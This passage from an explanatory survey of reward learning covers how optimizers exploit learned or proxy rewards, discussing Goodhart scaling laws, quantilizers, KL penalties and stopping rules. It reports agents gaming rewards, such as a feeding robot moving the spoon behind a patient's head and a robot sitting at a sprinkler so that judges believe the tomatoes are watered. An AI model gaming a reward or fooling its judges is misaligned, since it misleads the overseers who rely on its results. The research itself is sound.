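It is better to count disasters separately and search for them, for example by starting simulated runs on icy roads or in heavy traffic. Choosing runs this way reveals problems sooner, but the analyst must correct for that choice when using the runs to estimate how common the problems are.

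### Rewards that failed when researchers retrained on them

McKinney and colleagues made early systematic use of the first two steps. They learned rewards from comparisons of short stretches of behavior, which a computer judged using a known true reward. The behavior came from a policy that was training on the reward while it was still being learned. They then froze the reward and trained new policies on it.

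On the simulated robot Half-Cheetah, they varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps across settings and kept the number of comparisons the same. In each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Training the original policies longer improved them but made the new policies worse.

They suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behavior, so the comparisons contain little information about bad behavior or how to get from bad behavior to good. A new policy starts by moving at random, in states where the reward is least accurate. If this is right, the new policies may have gone wrong before reaching the optimum, so their failure would not show that the optimum itself is bad.

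In a second environment, a small grid with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little data from the other, and a single reward network sometimes assigned rewards there that were much too high. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks trained on resampled data, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging had little effect on the original policies, so someone who watched only those would have missed the improvement.

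Both environments are simple, and training the original policy for longer did not significantly worsen the failures in the grid experiments. The results show that retraining can reveal errors that don't appear in the original policy's behavior, but not how common such errors are in larger systems.

For failures at the optimum itself, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, provide clearer evidence. They learned rewards for three simulated robot tasks from 52,326 preferences each, again generated from a known true reward. One robot arm had to reach a target, another had to feed a patient, and a third had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. They trained policies on the learned and the true rewards, with three random starts for each:

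| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out preferences | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

They also checked whether the optimizer had caused the failure. On every task, the bad policy scored higher under the learned reward than the good one did. In the feeding task, for example, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124. The optimizer had therefore worked correctly, and a better one would not have helped.

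The feeding robot's mistake is an example of extrapolation. In most recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A reward that fell as the spoon got farther from the mouth would fit these runs, but so would one that kept rising as the spoon moved toward the back of the head. The learned reward was the second kind, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

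The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a folded arm that was also spinning above both. Joint speeds do not affect the true reward in this task. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant features, the policies became much better, while held-out accuracy improved only slightly. Across their experiments, held-out error predicted policy performance poorly. Some rewards with over 99% accuracy produced bad policies, and sometimes a more accurate reward produced a worse policy.

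### Optimizing harder against the same reward

These experiments compare policies at the end of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens during optimization. Human judgments would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a language model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to learn proxy rewards from its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized against each proxy, either by picking the best of $n$ responses or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

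The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$\text{best of }n:\;\; d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

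Independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused this fall, so either very large errors were unusually common or another kind of Goodhart effect, such as extremal Goodhart, caused it.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out error are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. So fit may help an analyst choose among similar rewards learned from the same kind of data, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them has a good optimum.

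In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the gold score at the best search length. With $M$ comparisons, this peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. That formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold model's labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, but under either formula each further gain takes many times more data.

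Their explanation starts from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. At best, it can pick the finest of those $2M$, which on average is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$$

better than an average response, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. (If only some of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the limit is lower.) The logarithm is the one that makes the optimizer's curse grow slowly, except that here it limits the real gain.

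Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the original model had already produced. They did not train any policies against the proxies or test people's preferences. Their theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards. Collecting judgments on the current optimum's behavior deliberately violates this assumption, and they leave that case to future work.

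### What ranked demonstrations supplied

There are also impressive successes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. For each of eight Atari games, they trained an agent on the real score and saved 12 games from different stages of its training. A neural network saw the screens, with the score and the number of lives hidden, and learned to give higher totals to play from higher-ranked games. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward alone:

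| Game | Best demonstration | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The table gives the best of three training runs for each game, which somewhat overstates the method's typical performance, but picking the best run is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in Breakout.

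An optimizer can therefore go well beyond the demonstrations and still do what people want. Rankings provide information that plain demonstrations lack. Any pair with unequal ranks rules out the all-zero reward. The ranked games also included a lot of bad play, so the reward could be trained to reflect what to avoid and which changes on the screen go with improvement. Two methods that imitated the demonstrations without using rankings did worse than T-REX in seven of the eight games. But one of them is known to be hard to train on Atari games, so rankings may not account for the whole difference.

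Rankings help an optimizer outside the range of the demonstrations only if the trend they reveal continues there. If the couriers ranked their recorded speeds, they would put 20 km/h above 15 and 15 above 10. An optimizer that extended this trend would still choose 60 km/h. If the records included one ride at 50 km/h, which has a reward of 3.7, the couriers would rank it below all the others, showing that the trend reverses. D-REX, which creates its own rankings, has the same difficulty.

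Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true score on play that was much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in five games, and the new agent beat the best demonstration in all five. Agreement was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. The new agent did slightly better than the best demonstration in Pong and 40 times better in Q\*bert, but scored nothing in Hero. In Q\*bert, it had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained. Nobody could have predicted from the comparison that Q\*bert would go well and Hero badly, but watching each new agent play once would have shown it.

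### Repairing a reward from the behavior it induces

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for the fifth step of the test, repair. The method starts with a human-written proxy reward $\hat R_{\text{proxy}}$, but an analyst could start with an inferred reward instead. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and asks people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates current practice. It then learns a correction $g$ and uses $\hat R_{\text{proxy}}+g$ as the reward for the next round.

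Many corrections would explain the same comparisons. If people prefer run A to run B and the proxy ranks B higher, the method could raise the reward for A or lower the reward for B. To choose between them, it minimizes

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{pref}}}_{\text{misfit to preferences}}+\;\lambda_1\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{pairs the proxy ranked correctly}}+\;\lambda_2\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]}_{\text{pairs it ranked wrongly}},$$

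where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along run $\tau$. The second term leaves the reward alone where it already agrees with people. The third leaves the preferred run alone, so the correction falls mainly on the run that the proxy overrated. This is a sensible default for an optimum, because an optimizer seeks out overestimates. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the repaired reward improves, so the method can also correct values that are too low.

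Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose, and on a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The original proxies led to bad policies in all four. Policies trained on the repaired proxies beat the reference policy in every environment, and within the budgets tested the method matched or outperformed every alternative, usually with fewer preferences. They later repeated the main comparison with six more random starts, using fewer rounds in most environments. The method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every environment except traffic. After the first round of preferences, no alternative significantly beat it.

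Two of the alternative methods went wrong in the tomato grid. One also corrected the proxy, but it compared runs of the current policy only with each other. It kept raising the reward for tomatoes on the robot's usual route, so the robot never explored the rest of the grid. Another learned a reward from scratch, and its performance rose and fell as preferences accumulated. After 1,800 preferences, it had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although only the first visit waters it, and the robot kept returning to the same one. More preferences can make a policy worse, so a good test result from one round may not hold in the next.

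The number of preferences can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the traffic and tomato environments, each round used 19 runs of each policy and compared every run of one with every run of the other, giving 361 preferences. But the new policy still had only 19 independent runs. If judges scored those runs from 0 to 1, the average score would have a margin of 0.31.

### Guarantees for repeated repair

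Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for a variant of the method, cumulative regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. Cumulative regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far the policies compared in each round fall short of the best one. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. A small average does not guarantee that the policy in the latest round is good.

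The proof assumes that the return of a run is a weighted sum of known features, with known limits on the size of the features and the weights. It also assumes that people choose between two runs according to the Boltzmann model, and it covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. When comparing the current optimum with the reference policy would not be informative enough, the variant has to explore by comparing the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, among those that could still be the best.

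The researchers left this exploration out of their four main experiments because it is impractical in complex environments, so the regret bound does not cover those results. They did test the full variant in three random environments with six states each. Over 50,000 rounds, cumulative regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$, as predicted. However, they used a much smaller confidence margin than the theorem requires to get the method to rule out any policies.

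A different theorem covers the version without exploration. If the optimal policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Because the policy has not changed, people have already compared its runs with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward matches people's rankings in all the comparisons. The policy is optimal under that reward, so each of its runs must score at least as high as every reference run. People must therefore also rank each of its runs at least as high as every reference run.

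This theorem assumes that people never make a mistake and always prefer the run whose choices lose less compared with optimal play. It also assumes that the comparisons include every run that either policy could produce, so a rare disaster can't go unnoticed as it can with a finite sample. The guarantee lapses whenever the policy changes, because the comparisons then describe an earlier policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also retrained new policies on the repaired rewards, citing McKinney and colleagues' results. The new policies were close to optimal in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments. Training for longer than in the repair rounds gave the same or better results in traffic and pandemic control, but much longer training eventually made the glucose policy worse. People's comparisons had covered the behavior that optimization produced in the usual number of steps, and more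 steps produced different behavior. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair, which makes the new policy more likely to resemble the tested one.

### When the judges are wrong

A sample of 1,000 runs gives the average *judged* score to within 0.043. If judges overrate the policy's behavior by 0.2, the true average could be 0.24 below the measured average. Ten times as many runs would cut the margin to 0.014 but leave the judges' 0.2 error unchanged.

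In nearly all the experiments above, a computer judged the behavior using the true reward, sometimes with random mistakes, so the results show how well the test works when the judge knows the goal. Brown and colleagues also tried human judges. They showed online workers pairs of Atari games with a short description of the goal, collected six answers for each pair and took the most common one. Even without ties and pairs whose most common answer was "Not Sure", the rankings were only 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games, which suggests that a learned reward can still be useful when many of the rankings are wrong, if the mistakes are not too systematic.

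Mistakes about unfamiliar behavior are more likely to be systematic. In the tomato grid, visiting a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. The simulated judges did not make this mistake because they knew which tomatoes the robot had watered. A person who saw only how the tomatoes looked would approve of a robot that stayed at the sprinkler, and a repair based on that person's judgment would preserve the mistake.

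Delayed effects are also hard to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that found people's choices between short clips depend less on the rewards in each clip than on how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Judging that requires some idea of what will follow. People can predict this fairly well in familiar situations, but a new optimum may lead to situations they predict poorly. Judging whole runs lets them see more of the outcome but makes it harder to learn which step caused a problem. It does not help with effects that appear after the run ends, such as back trouble from years of riding a moped.

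The delivery company could test its judges by showing them old rides and checking whether they can pick out the couriers who later got hurt. But the old rides are all on bicycles, so a judge who does well on them may still be wrong about mopeds.

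## Deciding how far to optimize

The delivery company can improve on current practice even if nobody can judge what riding at 60 km/h is like. Its couriers split their time equally between 10, 15 and 20 km/h. If they always rode at 20, the average value of a ride would rise from 13.5 to 17.0, with a coverage ratio of only 3. An analyst who can't vouch for the optimum can often vouch for a policy like this one, which uses the inferred reward to choose among things people already do.

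### Drawing from the best of what people did

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a general method called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, motivates the method with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks demonstrated outcomes by their inferred reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches the best outcome in the demonstrations.

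The quantilizer makes an outcome in the top fraction at most $1/q$ times as likely as in the demonstrations, and gives every other outcome probability zero. The coverage ratio is therefore at most $1/q$, and the average error is at most $1/q$ times the average error on the demonstrations. If the average error on the demonstrations is 0.001 and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's average error is at most 0.1. If the outcomes are whole runs, the limit on the coverage ratio also applies to every state and action, because a policy's occupancy is an average over its runs. No policy with the same limit has a higher inferred reward, since the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked outcomes as much probability as the limit allows.

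*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple. Someone who searched the heap for the highest-scoring apple might pick the rotten one.

The bound also helps an analyst choose $q$. Suppose the inferred rewards of demonstrated outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the average error is 0.001. Ignoring the demonstrators' own small error, the guaranteed gain over them is the predicted gain minus $0.001/q$:

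| $q$ | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.003 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The guarantee peaks near $q=0.003$. A smaller $q$ adds little predicted gain and a lot of possible error. If the average error were 0.01, the best $q$ would be about 0.03 and the guaranteed gain about 1.9, so an inferred reward with ten times the average error can still be optimized a good deal.

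A simpler method is to draw $n$ outcomes and keep the one with the highest inferred reward. An outcome can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it is at most $n$ times its usual probability, so the coverage ratio is at most $n$. Best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$, but it is less efficient within that limit because 37% of the time none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%.

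Both methods also multiply the risks that people already take. If one ride in 10,000 ends in a crash and crashes are common among the rides with the highest inferred reward, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could crash once in 100 rides.

### When the guarantee applies

In the bound above, an average error of 0.001 is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. Knowing only that the signed errors average nearly zero is much weaker evidence. Suppose the inferred reward is 10 too high for half of the demonstrated outcomes and 10 too low for the other half. The errors average zero, but a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ may choose only from the overestimated half.

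Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which strategy has the best guarantee when the analyst knows only the reward's average signed error. If the reward never underestimates an outcome by more than a fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If the reward can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. If it never overestimates an outcome by more than a fixed amount, the best choice is either imitation or full optimization, which can then fall short of the predicted reward by at most that amount. Quantilizers are therefore most useful against a few large overestimates.

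Carey also tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line beyond a hill but earned reward for being far to the right, and an optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an optimizer made it fall over. In the third, a pinball game, an optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely, which the true reward penalized.

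The quantilizers beat full optimization in all three tasks. In the robot task, they did much better than imitation with $q=0.01$ and about the same with larger values of $q$, but in the car and pinball tasks they did somewhat worse. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Sample size may partly explain the pinball result, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 of the 3,835 robot runs. The bound assumes that the analyst can draw unlimited samples of people's behavior, and a learner trained on only four games will make mistakes of its own.

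### Limits on single actions

An analyst might limit how much the policy can change the probability of each action, rather than of each whole run. This is easier to enforce, but it guarantees much less. Suppose a ride has 20 junctions and couriers turn left or right equally often at each, so that all $2^{20}$ routes (about a million) are equally likely. A policy that always follows one route makes each turn on it only twice as often as the couriers do at that junction, but it takes the whole route about a million times as often. If the inferred reward is 1,000 too high for that route and correct for the others, the average error is about 0.001 on the demonstrations and 1,000 under the new policy.

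The ratios multiply because each turn determines which junctions the courier can reach next. If the courier made 20 unrelated choices and the reward counted each one separately, limiting the ratio to 2 for every choice would also limit the occupancy ratio to 2. An analyst who relies on the per-choice limit for this reason has to know that no combination of individually harmless choices is harmful.

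Limiting occupancy avoids the problem. The analyst can search for the policy with the highest inferred return among those that visit no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the demonstrators did. With finitely many states and actions, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The average error is still at most $C$ times the error on the demonstrations. The solution's inferred return is also at least as high as that of a quantilizer over whole runs with $q=1/C$, because the quantilizer satisfies the same limit.

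In larger environments, the analyst has to estimate the ratios and usually replaces the strict limit with a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, penalize changes in occupancy instead of changes in actions. The amount of protection depends on how the penalty measures change.

### Penalizing distance from the demonstrations

The most common penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its purpose is to keep the trained model close to the original, where the learned reward is more reliable. For outcomes $x$, the optimizer maximizes

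$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R(x)]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)=\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_D(x)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the optimizer must gain to justify moving one unit, called a nat, away from the demonstrations. Because of the logarithm, the penalty grows slowly even when the coverage ratio is enormous. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability onto an outcome that people reach once in a million runs. The divergence is

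$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.000001}+0.9\ln 0.9\approx 1.06\text{ nats}.$$

If the inferred reward is 1,000 too high for that outcome, the error inflates the policy's expected reward by 100. A quantilizer with $q=0.35$ moves just as far from the demonstrations, since its divergence is $\ln(1/q)$. But its coverage ratio is at most 2.9, so the same error could add only about 0.003. Two policies at the same KL distance can therefore differ by a factor of 35,000 in their exposure to one error.

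Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Such errors let a policy gain any amount of false reward while staying as close to the original as desired. The policy picks a high level of error and takes outcomes above it just often enough. The table gives the cost of gaining at least 100 in this way, when the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed):

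| Error is at least | Share of outcomes moved there | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.75 nats | 99.7 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.027 nats | 100.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0004 nats | 100.0 nats |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy does better by choosing larger errors less often, and the penalty soon becomes negligible. Its outcomes are then almost always ordinary. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy cannot raise it by much, so the optimizer gains unlimited inferred reward but almost no true reward.

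Optimizing further is safer when errors are light-tailed. Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The best policy under the penalty then raises the average true reward and the average error by $1/\lambda$ each, so halving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles both gains from 1 to 2. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

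The independence assumption is important, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution and the errors are normal and average zero at every level of true reward, but only outcomes with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error. Raising the minimum inferred reward eventually selects only outcomes with large errors, so the average true reward approaches a fixed limit. (They give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because an outcome with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the threshold.)

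Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for language and found them consistent with light tails. They used an automated search to find text with a very high reward, then calculated the divergence needed to produce the best result 1% of the time. It was 13.35 nats, for a gain in reward of less than 0.03, which is very little for an optimizer to gain from that much divergence. This is reassuring about those models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Since the tails look light, Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and true reward.

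Capping the reward rules out unlimited false gains, but a cap of 1,000 would still allow a false gain of 100 for 1.06 nats. A cap can also distort the goal. An agent trading stocks with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a loss far beyond the cap.

Some penalties respond more strongly to large ratios. The $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures coverage in Tang and colleagues' bound, is about 10,000 for the policy with a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats, and about 1.9 for the comparable quantilizer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) makes the same comparison for the optimal penalized policies. If the largest reward is 10 times the weight on the penalty, a $\chi^2$ penalty keeps every ratio to roughly 10 or less, while a KL penalty allows ratios of up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a KL penalty to occupancy instead of actions does not fix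 this weakness, because it comes from the logarithm.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Limits on the coverage ratio are based on the worst case for outcomes far from the demonstrations. In practice, optimizing an imperfect reward often does no harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often it does harm. They simulated grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and used mixtures of the two as proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true return, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

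Their explanation uses the geometry of occupancy. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. The proxy and true rewards are each a direction in this space. An optimizer that starts inside the polytope moves in the proxy's direction, and as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90°, the true return rises too. Eventually the optimizer reaches a wall. It then moves along the wall in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, which may lower the true return. Each further wall changes its direction again, so the true return could start to fall at any of them.

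For example, suppose a courier starts by dividing time equally between parcels, groceries and waiting. The inferred reward per step is 1 for parcels, 0.8 for groceries and 0 for waiting, while the true values are 0.8, 1 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is 22°. The optimizer first reduces waiting, adding more parcel time than grocery time, until no waiting is left:

| Point on the path | Parcels | Groceries | Waiting | Inferred reward | True reward |
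|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First wall | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Optimum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both rewards penalize waiting, so the first stage improves both. After that, the optimizer can gain only by replacing groceries with parcels, which the two rewards score differently.

### A stopping rule and what it costs

Suppose the analyst knows that the angle between the inferred and true rewards is at most $\theta$. If the optimizer's next move makes an angle $\psi$ with the inferred reward, it makes an angle of at most $\psi+\theta$ with the true one. The move cannot lower the true return as long as this sum is at most 90°, or equivalently as long as $\cos\psi\ge\sin\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the optimizer when

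$$\frac{\text{increase in inferred return}}{\text{distance moved in occupancy}}<\sin\theta\,\lVert\hat R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\hat R\rVert$ is the increase per unit of distance when no wall is in the way. For the courier, $\sin 22^\circ$ is 0.37. The first stage gains the full rate and the second only 19% of it, so the rule stops the optimizer at the first wall, where the true reward is highest on this path. As the optimizer meets more walls its rate of gain can only fall, so once the rule applies, no later stretch is certain to be safe either.

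The rule prevented a fall in the true return in every experiment. But it has to stop as soon as *any* reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the true one would keep rising. If the couriers had valued parcels at 1 and groceries at 0.9, the rule would have stopped at the same wall and given up 0.04. In the experiments, this caution was often expensive. The table gives the true reward lost by stopping early, for an optimizer that maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness:

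| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |

Half of the runs with random transitions lost almost nothing, while some runs elsewhere lost nearly all of the available reward. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

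On average, stopping early gave up much more true return than it saved. When Karwowski and colleagues varied the number of states in random environments, true return fell by an average of less than 3% of the range of possible returns, counting runs with no fall. Even among runs where true return did fall, their fitted trend suggests that stopping early helped on average only if the fall exceeded about 21% of that range. The trend is rough, but it supports their advice to use the stopping rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

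The proxies in these experiments were random mixtures, which spread their errors over the whole environment. An inferred reward is likely to be accurate where people went and may be badly wrong elsewhere, so falls could be rarer, or much deeper than 3%. An analyst can therefore learn little about a particular inferred reward from these percentages.

The rule also requires a limit on the angle, and demonstrations cannot provide one. The angle compares the two rewards over every direction a policy could move in, including directions no demonstrator could take. Suppose groceries are a new service, absent from the company's records. If their true value is 1, the angle is 22°, but if it is −5, the angle is 102° and even the first stage can lower the true reward. The records are the same in both cases. If the analyst sets the limit too low, the result can be as bad as optimizing without a stopping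 rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Only the judgments would help in the grocery example. They also describe a procedure of optimizing until the rule applies, getting better information about the true reward, and continuing with a smaller angle. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy under the true reward if the information keeps improving without limit. They have not tested the procedure, but it would call on experts when the remaining uncertainty starts to matter.

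### Optimizing a lower bound

A pessimistic optimizer subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the inferred reward and maximizes the result. Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower bound on the true return that holds for every policy, and let $\pi_L$ be the policy with the highest lower bound. Then

$$J_R(\pi_L)\ge L(\pi_L)\ge L(\pi^\star),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\text{regret}\le J_R(\pi^\star)-L(\pi^\star).$$

The bound on regret no longer includes the overestimation of the chosen policy. Ordinary optimization can select a policy because its value is overestimated, but pessimistic optimization falls short of the truly best policy only if the lower bound for that policy is too low. The same argument shows that the true value of $\pi_L$ is at least the lower bound for the demonstrators' own policy, and that bound is usually close to the true value of their policy.

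The lower bound has to come from assumptions like those in the earlier section on bounding the error. For the couriers, stronger assumptions allow the pessimistic optimizer to go further:

| Assumption | Speed chosen | True value | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value changes by at most 3 per km/h | 20 km/h | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| The slope changes by at most 0.14 per km/h | 22 km/h | 18.1 | 1.9 |
| The value is a multiple of $x$ plus a multiple of $x^3$, with errors of up to 0.2 at 10 and 20 km/h | 27 km/h | 19.7 | 0.3 |

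The last row assumes that the fitted curve is exact, which the analyst can't know. Under the weakest assumption, the optimizer stays within the recorded speeds and loses 3 of a possible 20, whereas optimizing the straight line loses 40.

Pessimism can fail to reduce the danger if it penalizes the wrong kind of uncertainty. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses pessimism to infer rewards from recordings alone. The method first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then infers a reward while assuming that the expert avoids states and actions where the model is uncertain. On simulated robots, it beat earlier methods by a large margin, especially with few expert demonstrations.

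Zeng and colleagues' penalty covers uncertainty about what an action leads to, but not about how much people value the result. A company with thousands of hours of test-track data could predict exactly how a moped moves at 60 km/h, so the penalty there would be close to zero, even though no courier has ever revealed what such a ride is worth. Their main theorem guarantees that the inferred reward explains the expert's behavior nearly as well as possible, given enough data about the environment in the states the expert visits. It does not bound the reward's error at an optimum outside those states.

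*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to the reward itself, for best-of-$n$ selection of a language model's answers. The researchers train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction is poor on unusual answers, so they use its error as the penalty. They trained the network only on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$, then at $n=512$:

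| Test | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. It also raised the peak score on all three tests. But on the two tests unlike the network's training data, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward was evidently a poor guide there, and a good uncertainty estimate should have reduced its weight to almost zero.

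The design of the penalty also affects accuracy. When the researchers trained the network to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at $n=512$ never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their version. In practice, no such penalty gives a proven lower bound. The penalty measures how unusual an answer looks, so it cannot detect a mistake that is common among ordinary answers.

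The paper also criticizes limits on how far the whole distribution of answers can move, because they hold back good unusual answers as much as bad ones. Judging each answer separately avoids this problem, but only if the estimate used can distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones.

### Weighing caution against the possible loss

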